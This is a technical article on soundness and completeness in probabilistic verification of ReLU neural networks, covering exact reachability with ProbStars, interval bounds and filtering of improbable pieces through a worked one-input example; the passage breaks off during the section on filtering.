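# Soundness and completeness of probabilistic verification for neural networks

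## What is being bounded, and what soundness and completeness require

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Probabilistic verification treats the input as random. A probabilistic verifier takes a network, a probability distribution over its inputs and a property that the outputs should have, and computes the probability that the property fails, either as a number or as an interval. Engineers can use this probability when sensor noise disturbs a controller's input. Auditors can use it when they check a hiring or credit network for fairness, since a common fairness criterion compares two groups' probabilities of getting a favourable decision.

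Researchers judge a verifier by its soundness (roughly, whether its answers are true) and its completeness (roughly, whether it always reaches an answer). Both terms have standard definitions for yes-or-no questions about a network. They need more care for probabilities, because an interval can contain the true probability and still be too wide to be useful, and because a method called "exact" may be exact only under an assumption.

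### The network, its inputs and the violation probability

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. A layer that receives a vector z returns σ(Wz + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases and σ is an activation function. In a ReLU network, σ applies ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) to each coordinate, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. When it is fixed which ReLUs return zero and which pass their argument through, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. The network is therefore affine (a linear map plus a constant) on each of finitely many parts of the input space, called *pieces*. Exact methods work through the pieces one at a time, for instance with ProbStars, which are sets that carry a Gaussian distribution along with their linear constraints.

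The input x follows a stated distribution P, often a Gaussian when it models noise, or a uniform distribution over a box when the analyst wants to know what share of the box is bad. A *satisfaction function* g(x, y) of the input x and the output y encodes the property. It is negative exactly where the input and output violate the property. If the property consists of several linear constraints on y, g can be the smallest of their margins, so that one broken constraint is enough to make it negative. Writing f for the network, the violation set and the *violation probability* are

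V = {x : g(x, f(x)) < 0} and p = P(V).

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses the same sign convention for g but bounds the probability that g is at least zero, which is 1 − p. Subtracting its lower bound from 1 therefore gives an upper bound on p, and vice versa.

P(V) is defined only if V is measurable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *PREMAP* that this holds for the usual properties because a network is a continuous function, and the set of inputs that a continuous function maps into a polyhedron is measurable.

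A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to try out every definition. Let x be standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), let

y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 2),

and let y above 0.5 count as a violation, so that g = 0.5 − y. The network has three pieces. For x below −2 the output is −x − 2, between −2 and 1 it is zero, and above 1 it is x − 1. It passes 0.5 when x is above 1.5 or below −2.5. For a standard normal input the error function erf gives the probability of any interval,

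P(a ≤ x ≤ b) = ½ [erf(b/√2) − erf(a/√2)],

and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use the product of such terms, one per coordinate, for boxes in higher dimensions. Here the two tails give

p = P(x > 1.5) + P(x < −2.5) = 0.0668 + 0.0062 = 0.0730.

You can find V by inspection when a network has one input, but not for the networks in ACAS Xu, the field's standard benchmark. Its 45 small networks issue turn advisories to unmanned aircraft, and each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

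The value of p depends on the distribution the analyst specifies. If the analyst knows that distribution only roughly, p becomes a range. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how to propagate this imprecise knowledge through a network to obtain sound bounds for linear safety properties, but the method has no implementation yet.

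### Ordinary verification

Ordinary verification involves no distribution. The analyst names an input set and asks whether it contains any point of V. In the running example, x = 2 gives y = 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so this one counterexample makes the answer "violated". The answer would be the same if the limit were 4, even though violations would then require x above 5 or below −6 and have a probability of about 3 in ten million, a quarter of a million times smaller than before.

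*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes sound and complete tools in general because knowing that a violating input exists is often not enough to judge how susceptible a network is. For example, *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier for ReLU networks, tested it on the ACAS Xu benchmark. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples on 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. A counterexample on each of these networks doesn't show whether the violation occurs on one input in ten or one in a billion. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) therefore replaces the yes-or-no question with the *violation rate*, the share of permitted inputs that violate the property, which is p under a uniform distribution.

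The usual definitions of soundness and completeness come from the yes-or-no setting. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines them for a solver that may answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown". The solver is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and the property fails whenever it answers "violated". Termination after finitely many steps is a separate requirement.

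Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, is sound but incomplete. It computes guaranteed output bounds from input bounds, one operation at a time. For inputs from −2.4 to 1.4, y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 2) never exceeds 0.4. Both x − 1 and −x − 2 lie in [−3.4, 0.4], so interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by [0, 0.4] and their sum by [0, 0.8]. The upper bound is too high because the method treats the ReLUs separately, although no input makes both positive at once. It therefore can't prove that y stays within a limit of 0.5. Splitting the input interval at zero gives bounds of [0, 0.4] on each half, which proves that it does. Combining bounds with splitting in this way is one route to a complete verifier.

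Definitions of soundness and completeness differ. Suppose a solver answered "violated" on this interval because the computed range [0, 0.8] crosses 0.5. Under the definitions of Liu and colleagues, the solver would be sound, because it never wrongly claimed safety, but incomplete. Boetius and colleagues call a verifier sound only if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine, so under their definition the solver is unsound. Either definition works for someone who only wants to certify safety. Sound bounds on a probability require the stricter definition, with both labels correct, because labeling a safe region "violating" pushes the lower bound on p too high.

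### What a probabilistic verifier can guarantee

Once the answer is a number, soundness and completeness break up into several guarantees.

| Guarantee | Definition | Example with p = 0.0730 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound interval | The reported [L, U] is certain to contain p | [0.05, 0.20] is sound, [0.08, 0.09] is not |
| Exact | The algorithm returns L = U = p | The sum of the two tail probabilities, without rounding |
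| Convergent | The algorithm produces sound intervals whose width tends to zero as it runs | [0, 1], then [0.02, 0.18], and so on to any width |
| Decision-complete | The algorithm always settles, in finite time, whether a stated condition on probabilities holds | "Is p at most 0.1?" gets the answer yes |
| Probably sound | The answer is correct except with a failure probability that the user chooses in advance | An interval from random samples that misses p in at most one run in a thousand |

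The interval [0, 1] is sound for every network, distribution and property, but it gives no information. Similarly, an ordinary verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but uninformative. The interval is still a good starting point. *ProbReach* (2014), a tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, starts with [0, 1] and tightens the bounds as it proves results about parts of the parameter range. The interval always contains the true probability, so the user can stop the tool at any time and keep a valid result.

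An algorithm can converge without being decision-complete. Suppose the condition is "p is at most c" and c equals p exactly. Intervals that close in on p from both sides contain c at every step, so no finite run can decide whether the condition holds. Boetius and colleagues exclude such ties by assumption before they prove their algorithm complete. They regard the restriction as mild because an analyst can always choose a slightly stricter condition, though that changes the question. Other decisions may need very little precision. If the condition is "p is at most 0.1", the interval [0, 0.09] is enough to show that it holds, even though the interval is at least as wide as p itself.

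A condition can also involve several probabilities. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, requires the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group, divided by the rate for an advantaged group, to be at least some threshold, commonly 0.8. Each rate is a conditional probability, which is a ratio of two probabilities, so Boetius and colleagues express the criterion using four probabilities and keep an interval for each. They use interval arithmetic to subtract the threshold from the ratio of the two rates, and tighten the four intervals until the sign of the result is certain.

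Zhang and colleagues apply the textbook definitions of soundness and completeness to a quantitative property, which is true if at least a given proportion of an input region, measured by volume, leads to outputs in a desired set. An algorithm is sound if every "true" it returns is correct, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "false" it returns is correct. The guarantee covers the true-or-false decision for inputs distributed uniformly over the region, so an algorithm can meet it without reporting the probability p.

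Probable soundness is a different and weaker kind of guarantee. In the running example, ten independent draws all land on safe inputs with probability 0.47, and a sample of any finite size could still miss every unsafe input. Sampling methods therefore attach a confidence level to their bounds. How much this matters in practice is debatable. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) compares its sampling-based tool VeriFair with FairSquare, a tool that never answers incorrectly, and likens FairSquare's guarantee to VeriFair's with the error probability set to zero. It adds that the error parameters in its experiments were so small that they had essentially no effect on the outputs. Boetius and colleagues still prefer bounds that hold with certainty where the stakes are high. Both positions are reasonable, but a report should not present one kind of bound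 as the other.

### The basic inequality

Sound intervals of the kind that ProbReach produces rest on one elementary fact. Let A be a set of inputs that lies wholly inside V, and let B be a set that lies wholly outside it. Then

P(A) ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(B).

For the left side, A is a subset of V, and a subset cannot have more probability than the set that contains it, so P(A) ≤ P(V) = p. For the right side, B is a subset of the complement of V, which has probability 1 − p, so P(B) ≤ 1 − p and therefore p ≤ 1 − P(B). The argument holds for any network, any distribution and any method of finding A and B. Boetius and colleagues prove the soundness of their bounds this way, and Li and colleagues use the same reasoning for a collection of safe and unsafe boxes.

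In the running example, suppose a verifier has shown that every x above 2 violates the property and that every x from −2 to 1 is safe. Then P(A) = 0.0228 and P(B) = 0.8186, and the sound interval is [0.0228, 0.1814]. Its width, 0.1587, is the probability of the inputs the verifier has not decided, which are those below −2 and those between 1 and 2. In general, A and B cannot overlap, so the width 1 − P(B) − P(A) is the probability of everything outside both, called the *undecided mass*, and a verifier can narrow the interval only by deciding more of the input space.

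A one-sided bound needs only one region. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, take an ellipsoid around the mean that contains the input with at least a chosen probability, and try to prove that the network maps all of it into the safe set. If the proof succeeds, the ellipsoid serves as B, and A stays empty. In one dimension the ellipsoid is an interval centred on the mean, and the largest safe one in the running example is [−1.5, 1.5]. It has probability 0.8664, so p is at most 0.1336. This bound is sound but nearly twice the true value. A better proof technique would not lower it, because an interval centred on zero cannot include the safe inputs between −2.5 and −1.5 without also including violating ones above 1.5. If the analyst knows only the mean and variance, the method uses Chebyshev's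 inequality instead of the Gaussian formula, and the same interval gives only p ≤ 1/1.5² = 0.444. Most of the gap between 0.444 and the true value comes from knowing less about the input.

### Four proof obligations

The inequality is correct, so any error in a reported interval must come from what the algorithm puts into the inequality. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), which bounds probabilities by collecting non-overlapping boxes, notes that the boxes can serve as a certificate because an outsider can recompute their volumes and confirm that they lie where they should. Extending this to sound intervals in general, and also requiring the intervals to be narrow, gives four checks.

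1. Every label is correct: regions in A lie wholly inside V, and regions in B lie wholly outside it.
2. The sums count no probability twice and lose none that the bound relies on.
3. The probability of each region is right, or errs on the safe side.
4. The undecided mass is zero, or tends to zero.

A verifier that meets the requirements for labels, sums and probabilities produces a sound interval. The undecided probability mass determines whether the result is also exact or convergent.

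An algorithm that tested only the midpoint of the interval [1, 3] would find y = 1 at x = 2 and label the whole interval violating. The lower bound would become P(1 ≤ x ≤ 3) = 0.157, more than twice the true p. Bound propagation avoids this error. On [1.6, 3], interval arithmetic puts y in [0.6, 2] and g in [−1.5, −0.1], so g is negative throughout, which proves the violating label. On [1, 3], it puts g in [−1.5, 0.5], so the interval stays undecided. Random samples can still guide the search, because a bad sample slows it but cannot make a label wrong if bound propagation assigns the labels. Li and colleagues use samples to choose where to cut, then label the resulting boxes with CROWN, a bound propagation method that tracks linear functions of the input instead of plain intervals.

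If a verifier adds the probabilities of overlapping regions, it counts the overlap twice, and its lower bound can exceed p. For example, adding the probabilities of the violating regions (1.5, 3) and (2, ∞) gives 0.0655 + 0.0228 = 0.0882, but p is 0.0730. Li and colleagues let their boxes meet only on their faces, which is enough under a Gaussian because a face has probability zero. It would not be enough for a variable such as age in whole years, where a single value can have positive probability. Boetius and colleagues handle that case by rounding the two ends at a cut to different integers, so that no value belongs to both sides.

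The effect of lost probability depends on how the algorithm computes its upper bound. The bound 1 − P(B) needs no proof that the regions cover the input space, because any input the algorithm missed is outside B and already counts as a possible violation. An algorithm can instead add the probabilities of the violating and undecided regions. This sum equals 1 − P(B) if the regions cover the input space, but is too small if they do not. Suppose a verifier examines only inputs from −2 upwards and decides all of them correctly, with violations above 1.5. No region remains undecided, so the sum gives an upper bound of 0.0668, which is below p and therefore false. The other formula gives 1 − P(−2 ≤ x ≤ 1.5) = 0.0896. The interval [0.0668, 0.0896] is sound, and its width is the probability of the missed tail.

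The same distinction applies when a method replaces an unbounded input space with a large box. Li and colleagues suggest a box that contains, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. Because they subtract the probability of the proved regions from 1, the bounds remain sound despite the inputs outside the box. Those inputs do widen the interval. The algorithm stops when the total probability of the unknown boxes falls below a tolerance ε, so the final interval can exceed ε by up to the probability outside the box, which is less than 0.00001 in this example.

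**Probabilities of regions.** Any error in P(A) or P(B) must be an underestimate, because overestimating P(A) can push the lower bound above p, and overestimating P(B) can push the upper bound below it. Even rounding can make a bound false. In the running example, p is 0.0730169 to seven decimals, so 0.0730 is a valid lower bound but a false upper bound. The interval [0.0730, 0.0731] is sound, but "exactly 0.0730" is strictly wrong.

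**Undecided mass.** Suppose a verifier cuts the input line into boxes of width w and labels them by interval arithmetic. Once w is small, only the boxes next to −2.5 and 1.5 remain undecided, and their probability is roughly 0.15w. Boxes 0.01 wide leave about 0.0015 undecided. Halving the width halves this remainder, but it never reaches zero, because even a box that begins exactly at 1.5 contains one safe point, 1.5 itself, so the verifier cannot label the box violating. The probability intervals therefore converge without becoming exact. In general, convergence requires bounds that tighten as the boxes shrink, a search that eventually refines every undecided region, and a boundary g = 0 that has probability zero.

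An exact method removes the remainder by solving for the boundary. On the piece where x > 1, the output is y = x − 1, so y > 0.5 becomes x > 1.5, and the verifier can integrate the density over that set.

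## Exact reachability: cutting the input space into linear pieces

In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, an algorithm has to find the linear pieces before it can solve for the boundary on each. It can find them by sending the whole input set through the network and cutting the set wherever the input to a ReLU changes sign. Researchers call this exact reachability analysis because it produces exactly the set of outputs the network can reach. To get a probability, the algorithm must also track which inputs lead to each part of that output set.

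### Star sets and ProbStars

A *star set*, or star, describes a set of points by means of a vector of variables α = (α₁, …, α_m):

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

The vector c is the centre, the columns of V are the generators, and Cα ≤ d is a list of linear constraints on the variables α. Every bounded convex polyhedron is a star, because setting c = 0 and V to the identity matrix makes α the point itself.

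In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used stars to analyse ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, because the two operations the analysis needs take little computation on stars. An affine layer maps c + Vα to (Wc + b) + (WV)α, so it changes the centre and the generators but not the constraints. Intersecting the star with a half-space {x : h·x ≤ r} adds one constraint, (hV)α ≤ r − h·c, and leaves the centre and generators unchanged. Earlier exact tools worked with polyhedra directly, and mapping a polyhedron through a layer takes a lot of computation. Tran and colleagues found that their star algorithm was more than 70 times faster than a polyhedron-based one.

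For probabilities, a more important property of stars is that the variables α keep the same meaning in every layer. The point c + Vα in a hidden layer therefore comes from the input c₀ + V₀α, where c₀ and V₀ are the input star's centre and generators.

Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a *ProbStar* as a star whose variables follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its probability is

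Pr(Cα ≤ d), where α ~ N(μ, Σ).

This formula does not include the centre or the generators. The probability of a ProbStar in the output layer is therefore the probability of the inputs that lead there, and the algorithm never needs a density for the output, which often has none. In the running example, y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 2) is exactly zero with probability 0.8186.

### The algorithm

Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, describe a verification tool that applies the star algorithm to ProbStars. The algorithm starts with a single set, the input, and works through the network layer by layer. It applies the layer's weights and biases to the centre and generators, then takes the neurons one at a time. On a given star, the value z that enters the ReLU of neuron i is an affine function of α,

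z = c_i + V_i α,

where V_i is row i of V. Two linear programs (optimization problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) give the smallest value l and the largest value u that z takes on the star. There are three cases.

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU returns zero throughout, so the algorithm sets c_i and V_i to zero.
- If l < 0 < u, the algorithm splits the star. One half receives the constraint c_i + V_i α ≥ 0 and keeps coordinate i. The other receives c_i + V_i α ≤ 0, and the algorithm sets its c_i and V_i to zero.

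After the last layer, the algorithm intersects each star with the unsafe region, computes the probability of each intersection and adds the results.

In the running example, the input star has centre 0, generator 1 and no constraints, so α = x. The first layer produces the vector (x − 1, −x − 2). Its first coordinate takes both signs, so the algorithm cuts the line at x = 1. Where x ≥ 1, the second coordinate is at most −3, and the algorithm sets it to zero without a split. Where x ≤ 1, the second coordinate ranges from −3 upwards, so the algorithm cuts again at x = −2. The output layer adds the two coordinates.

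| Piece | Hidden layer after the ReLUs | Output y | Probability of the piece | Violating part | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −2 | (0, −x − 2) | −x − 2 | 0.0228 | x < −2.5 | 0.0062 |
| −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.8186 | none | 0 |
| x ≥ 1 | (x − 1, 0) | x − 1 | 0.1587 | x > 1.5 | 0.0668 |

The probabilities of the violating parts add up to p = 0.0730. The outer pieces overlap in the output space, since x = 2 and x = −3 both give y = 1. This causes no double counting, because the algorithm adds the probabilities of sets of α, and those sets don't overlap.

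Since α also identifies the input, applying the final constraints on α with the input set's centre and generators gives the violating inputs. Tran and colleagues call the set of these inputs the complete counterexample set. In the example, it consists of the two rays x > 1.5 and x < −2.5.

Most of the computation goes into deciding which neurons to split, and rough ranges can replace many of the linear programs used for this. *Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks* gives each star an outer zonotope, a simpler set that contains it, to estimate l and u quickly. Ranges that are too wide don't make the result wrong, because they can only cause unnecessary splits. The 2019 algorithm already makes some unnecessary splits, since it computes the ranges once per layer and reuses them after each cut. In the running example, it would also split the piece x ≥ 1 on the second neuron, creating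 a fourth piece with x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −2, which is empty and adds nothing to the sum. A range that is too narrow can make the result wrong, because the algorithm would then apply one formula to inputs that need two.

### Why the probabilities add up to p

The proof is an induction over the steps of the algorithm. Let Q₀ be the set of all α that satisfy the input constraints. Each star in the algorithm's current list has its own set Q_j of permitted variables and its own formula c_j + V_j α. If the algorithm drops no pieces, three statements hold at every stage:

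1. Every α in Q₀ belongs to at least one Q_j.
2. If α belongs to Q_j, then c_j + V_j α is exactly the vector that the network has computed at this stage from the input c₀ + V₀α.
3. Any two different sets Q_j share only a set of probability zero.

At the start there is one star, and all three statements hold trivially. An affine layer leaves the sets Q_j unchanged, and W(c_j + V_j α) + b equals (Wc_j + b) + (WV_j)α, so the new formula still gives the network's value.

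For a ReLU on coordinate i, if l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the set stays the same and the new formula agrees with the ReLU at every point. If l < 0 < u, the algorithm splits the set into a half with z ≥ 0 and a half with z ≤ 0, which together cover it. Each half has the correct formula, including where z = 0, because both formulas give zero there. The halves meet only where z = 0. Since z takes both signs on the star, V_i cannot be zero, so c_i + V_i α = 0 describes a hyperplane in the space of α, which has probability zero under a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix. Halves of two different stars lie inside their parents, so they overlap no more than their parents did. All three statements therefore still hold after the step.

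A network with N neurons needs finitely many steps and produces at most 2^N stars. At the output, statements 1 and 2 imply that the violating parts of the Q_j together contain every violating α in Q₀ and no others. Statement 3 allows their probabilities to be added:

P(α ∈ Q₀ and the output violates the property) = Σ_j P(α ∈ Q_j and g < 0).

If Q₀ has probability 1, the left side is p. The verifier then returns L = U = p if it computes every term on the right correctly. For a Gaussian, each term is an integral over a polyhedron, which rarely has a closed form.

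The argument works for any distribution with a density over α, not only a Gaussian. The pieces depend on the distribution only if the algorithm applies a filtering threshold p_f. Without this threshold, an analyst who revises the mean or covariance can keep the pieces and recompute only their probabilities.

**Neurons that are constantly zero.** The inequalities in l < 0 < u must be strict to avoid counting pieces twice. Suppose the running example had another layer that applied a ReLU to y. On the middle piece y is always zero, so l = u = 0. A rule that split whenever l ≤ 0 ≤ u would create one piece with y ≥ 0 and another with y ≤ 0, and both would contain the whole original piece. The probabilities of all the pieces would then add up to 1.8186. Neurons that are constant on a piece are common in ReLU networks, because an inactive neuron returns zero on the entire piece.

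The output constraint needs the same care, because a violation means g < 0 but a star's constraints are not strict, so a star can only represent g ≤ 0. The difference has probability zero unless g is zero everywhere on a piece. If the limit on y in the running example were 0 instead of 0.5, the true violation probability would be 0.1814, the total for the two outer pieces. Using g ≤ 0 would add the middle piece and give 1. An implementation has to check for pieces on which g is constant and decide them separately.

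**Degenerate distributions.** The third statement fails if a hyperplane can have positive probability. Suppose a network has two inputs, where x₁ is standard normal and x₂ has mean and variance zero. If both are variables in the star and x₂ can range from −1 to 1, a neuron that receives x₂ will split at x₂ = 0. All the probability lies on that cut and both halves include it, so the total is 2. Moving the constant input into the centre c and keeping only x₁ as a variable fixes this. The neuron's range becomes [0, 0], so the algorithm does not split it.

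The requirement applies only to α. The values in a hidden layer usually have a degenerate distribution, for example whenever the layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, but the algorithm never computes probabilities over those values.

If a property requires several linear constraints to hold, the unsafe region is a union of half-spaces, and adding their probabilities would double-count outputs that violate two constraints. For unions of ProbStars that may overlap, Tran uses inclusion–exclusion, which adds the probabilities of the individual sets, subtracts those of the pairwise intersections, adds those of the triple intersections, and so on. With n sets there can be 2ⁿ − 1 terms. The calculation is shorter for a property of this form because the safe part of each piece is a single polyhedron, so the violating probability is the probability of the piece minus that of its safe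 part.

### What the word "exact" covers

The running example uses the whole real line as its input set. In StarV, Tran and colleagues define a ProbStar as an affine mapping of a truncated Gaussian, so the input set leaves out part of the distribution. This makes the meaning of an exact result less obvious, because three probabilities are each correct for a different question. Suppose the input set in the running example were −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, which has probability 0.9973. The exact algorithm would find 0.0703, the probability that x both lies in the set and violates the property. Dividing by 0.9973 gives 0.0705, the violation probability for an input known to lie in the set. The violation probability p under the original Gaussian is still 0.0730.

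StarV's results on ACAS Xu show how large the gap can become. For property 2 on one of the networks, without filtering, StarV computes the same lower and upper bound on the probability of violation, 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, so the result is exact for the input set. That set has probability 0.986574, which is 0.9973 to the fifth power, as it would be if each of five independent inputs were cut off at three standard deviations. StarV also computes a range for the untruncated Gaussian, where inputs outside the set may or may not violate the property. The upper end of that range is 0.0134, about 1,500 times the lower end.

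For property 4 on another network, the input set has probability 0.989244. This is 0.9973 to the fourth power, which is consistent with one input being constant. A constant input is the degenerate case above, and it is harmless as long as the centre includes the constant.

The proof takes the probability of each piece as given, and the same ACAS Xu table contains a discrepancy that errors in those probabilities might explain. For property 2, the table lists an exact probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ and an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ from ten million random samples. The estimate corresponds to four violating samples, but the exact probability predicts about 90, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Either one of the figures is wrong, or they refer to different distributions. The exact figure is a sum over 80,621 unsafe output sets whose average probability is about 10⁻¹⁰, so even tiny integration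 errors could matter.

### Which networks the method can handle

The proof requires each neuron's activation function to consist of finitely many affine pieces. ReLU has two pieces, as does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Satlin returns 0 for inputs below 0, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. It has three pieces, so a satlin neuron can split a star into three. StarV's quantitative analysis supports all three functions.

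Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere. With two or more inputs, even a sum of two sigmoid neurons crosses its threshold along a curved boundary, which no finite list of linear constraints can describe. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a tool for ordinary verification, therefore offers exact analysis for ReLU and satlin but only over-approximate analysis for sigmoid and tanh. The property must be piecewise linear for the same reason. If g multiplied two outputs, for instance, the part of a piece that violates the property would generally not be a polyhedron.

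The algorithm always terminates because there are finitely many pieces, but it may take a long time. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, 2^N is about 10⁹⁰. The actual number of pieces is far smaller because no input can produce most combinations of active and inactive neurons. StarV produced 376,352 output sets for the network in the property 2 example.

### Relaxing neurons instead of splitting them

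The number of stars grows because each split can double it. Tran and colleagues also give an over-approximate version of their 2019 algorithm, which never splits. It replaces the ReLU by a larger set that contains it. When l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU runs along zero from z = l to z = 0 and then rises to height u at z = u. The smallest convex set that contains this bent line is a triangle. The algorithm introduces a new variable β for the neuron's output and confines it to the triangle:

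β ≥ 0, β ≥ z and β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Each relaxed neuron therefore adds one variable and three constraints, and each layer's output remains a single star. This star contains every output the network can produce, along with some it cannot.

For a yes-or-no question, the over-approximate star method is sound but incomplete, like interval arithmetic, because it includes outputs the network can't produce. On ACAS Xu property 3, NNV's exact star method settled all 45 networks, while the over-approximate method settled 29 and left 16 unknown.

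Probabilities are harder to recover because β has no distribution of its own. In the actual network, β is a function of α, but the relaxation keeps only a range of permitted values of β for each α. Treating β as another Gaussian variable, or as uniform over its range, would assign probability to outputs that the network never produces.

Two sets of α do give valid bounds. Let U be the probability of the set of α for which *some* permitted choice of the new variables violates the property, and let L be the probability of the set for which *every* permitted choice does. The network's actual output is always one of the permitted choices, so L ≤ p ≤ U. To compute either bound, the verifier must first eliminate the new variables by projecting the polyhedron onto the space of α. U must also count inputs outside the truncated set as possible violations.

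In the running example, suppose −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 and both neurons are relaxed. The first neuron's input ranges from −4 to 2, so its output is at most (x + 3)/3. The second neuron's input ranges from −5 to 1, so its output is at most (3 − x)/6. Their sum can reach (x + 9)/6, which is at least 1 for every x in the set. The relaxation therefore allows a sum above the limit of 0.5 at every x, so U = 1. The lower limits of the two triangles coincide with the ReLUs, so L is 0.0703, the correct value for the truncated set. The resulting interval, [0.0703, 1], is sound but very wide.

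Assigning β₁ and β₂ independent uniform distributions would produce a number that is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on p. At x = 0 the true output is 0, which is safe. The relaxation permits β₁ between 0 and 1 and β₂ between 0 and 0.5, and their sum exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.75, so the calculation would count this safe input as three-quarters violating. If a violation instead meant that a single relaxed neuron's output was below some limit, the larger values of β added by the relaxation could make a violating input count as mostly safe.

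Splitting even one neuron helps a lot. Suppose the verifier cuts the set at x = 1 and relaxes only the second neuron on the part below. That neuron now receives values from −3 to 1, so its output is at most (1 − x)/4, which exceeds 0.5 only when x < −1. Adding the probability of the violating inputs above 1.5 and the probability outside the set gives U = 0.2255. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) combine splitting and relaxation in *BaB-prob*, which splits neurons one after another and uses linear bounds to bound the probability of each subproblem. They prove the method sound and complete for feedforward ReLU networks.

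StarV also has an "over-approximate" mode for ProbStars, but it drops intermediate sets whose probability is below the filtering threshold p_f instead of relaxing neurons. It therefore introduces no variables without a distribution. Whether its output is a proved bound depends on how it accounts for the dropped probability.

### Other ways to find the pieces

Any method that lists all the pieces can replace the star algorithm, since the final sum is the same. Boetius and colleagues name three sound general methods. Two of them, SpaceScanner by Converse and colleagues and an algorithm by Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues, divide the input space into disjoint polytopes. The third, by Morettin and colleagues, turns the problem into weighted model integration, a form of integration over logical formulas.

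SpaceScanner uses concolic (concrete and symbolic) execution, a software-testing technique that runs a program on a concrete input and records the branch taken at each decision as a symbolic condition. In a ReLU network, each neuron is a decision, and the recorded conditions are linear inequalities that describe the whole linear piece containing the input. A constraint solver then looks for an input that satisfies a different combination of conditions, and the process repeats.

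In the running example, x = 0 leaves both ReLUs inactive, which gives the piece −2 ≤ x ≤ 1. The solver might next propose x = 2 and then x = −3, which lie in the two outer pieces. One combination remains, with both ReLUs active, and the solver proves it impossible because it would require x > 1 and x < −2 at once. The method needs this last proof to establish statement 1 above, because otherwise it could have missed a piece. If the search stops earlier, the pieces found so far still give a sound interval, with the probability of the unexplored inputs as the undecided mass.

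Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues obtain their polytopes through reachable-set verification. Their method is closest to the star algorithm because both propagate whole sets through the network, whereas SpaceScanner starts from single inputs.

Weighted model integration leaves the enumeration to a logical solver. It takes a formula that combines true-or-false variables with linear inequalities over real ones, and a weight function w. For each assignment of truth values it integrates the weight over the real points that satisfy the formula, and then it adds the integrals:

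Σ_a ∫ w(x, a) dx, where for each assignment a the integral runs over the x that make the formula true.

The formula encodes a ReLU with input z and output h using a truth variable for "active". If the variable is true, the formula requires z ≥ 0 and h = z. If it is false, the formula requires z < 0 and h = 0. With g < 0 as a further condition and the input density as the weight, the total weight is p. Of the four assignments in the running example, three correspond to the pieces in the table, and the fourth is contradictory and contributes nothing. As before, the inequality z < 0 must be strict, because with z ≤ 0 a piece on which z is always zero would satisfy both cases and be counted twice.

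This formulation can handle discrete inputs, because a truth variable can represent a category such as "has a previous loan" as easily as the state of a neuron. It also separates the logic from the integration. When the density is a polynomial on each polytope, exact arithmetic can compute the integrals without error, which is not possible for Gaussian densities in general. The approach's performance on neural networks is hard to judge because, according to Boetius and colleagues, Morettin and colleagues published neither code nor running times.

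## Filtering: dropping improbable pieces and accounting for their mass

Most of the pieces that exact reachability analysis produces have very little probability. On the ACAS Xu network that StarV cut into 376,352 output sets, about 1% of the sets hold roughly 95% of the input set's probability, so nearly all the computation goes to sets that hold the remaining 5%. StarV therefore drops every set whose probability is below a user-chosen filtering threshold p_f. This can save a lot of time, but the resulting interval is sound only if the verifier accounts for the dropped probability.

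### The filtering rule

According to Tran and colleagues, the filter acts on intermediate sets inside the layers as well as on finished pieces. An intermediate star already has its set Q_j of permitted variables α, so the algorithm can compute P(Q_j). If P(Q_j) < p_f, the algorithm deletes the star and avoids processing it, and every piece that later splits would have created from it, in the remaining layers.

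Dropping a star early does not change which finished pieces survive, provided that the algorithm also tests the finished pieces. Splitting can only divide a star's probability, so every star that contains a given piece is at least as probable as the piece. A piece with probability p_f or more therefore survives every test. A less probable piece disappears either with one of the stars that contain it or when the algorithm tests the piece itself. If m_j is the probability of piece j, the discarded mass is

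D = Σ m_j, summed over all pieces with m_j < p_f.

The filter also limits how many sets the algorithm has to store. Overlaps between the surviving sets have probability zero, so the sets' probabilities add up to at most 1. Each surviving set has probability at least p_f, so at most 1/p_f sets can remain after a round of filtering. With p_f = 0.00001, the limit is 100,000 sets, however many neurons the network has.

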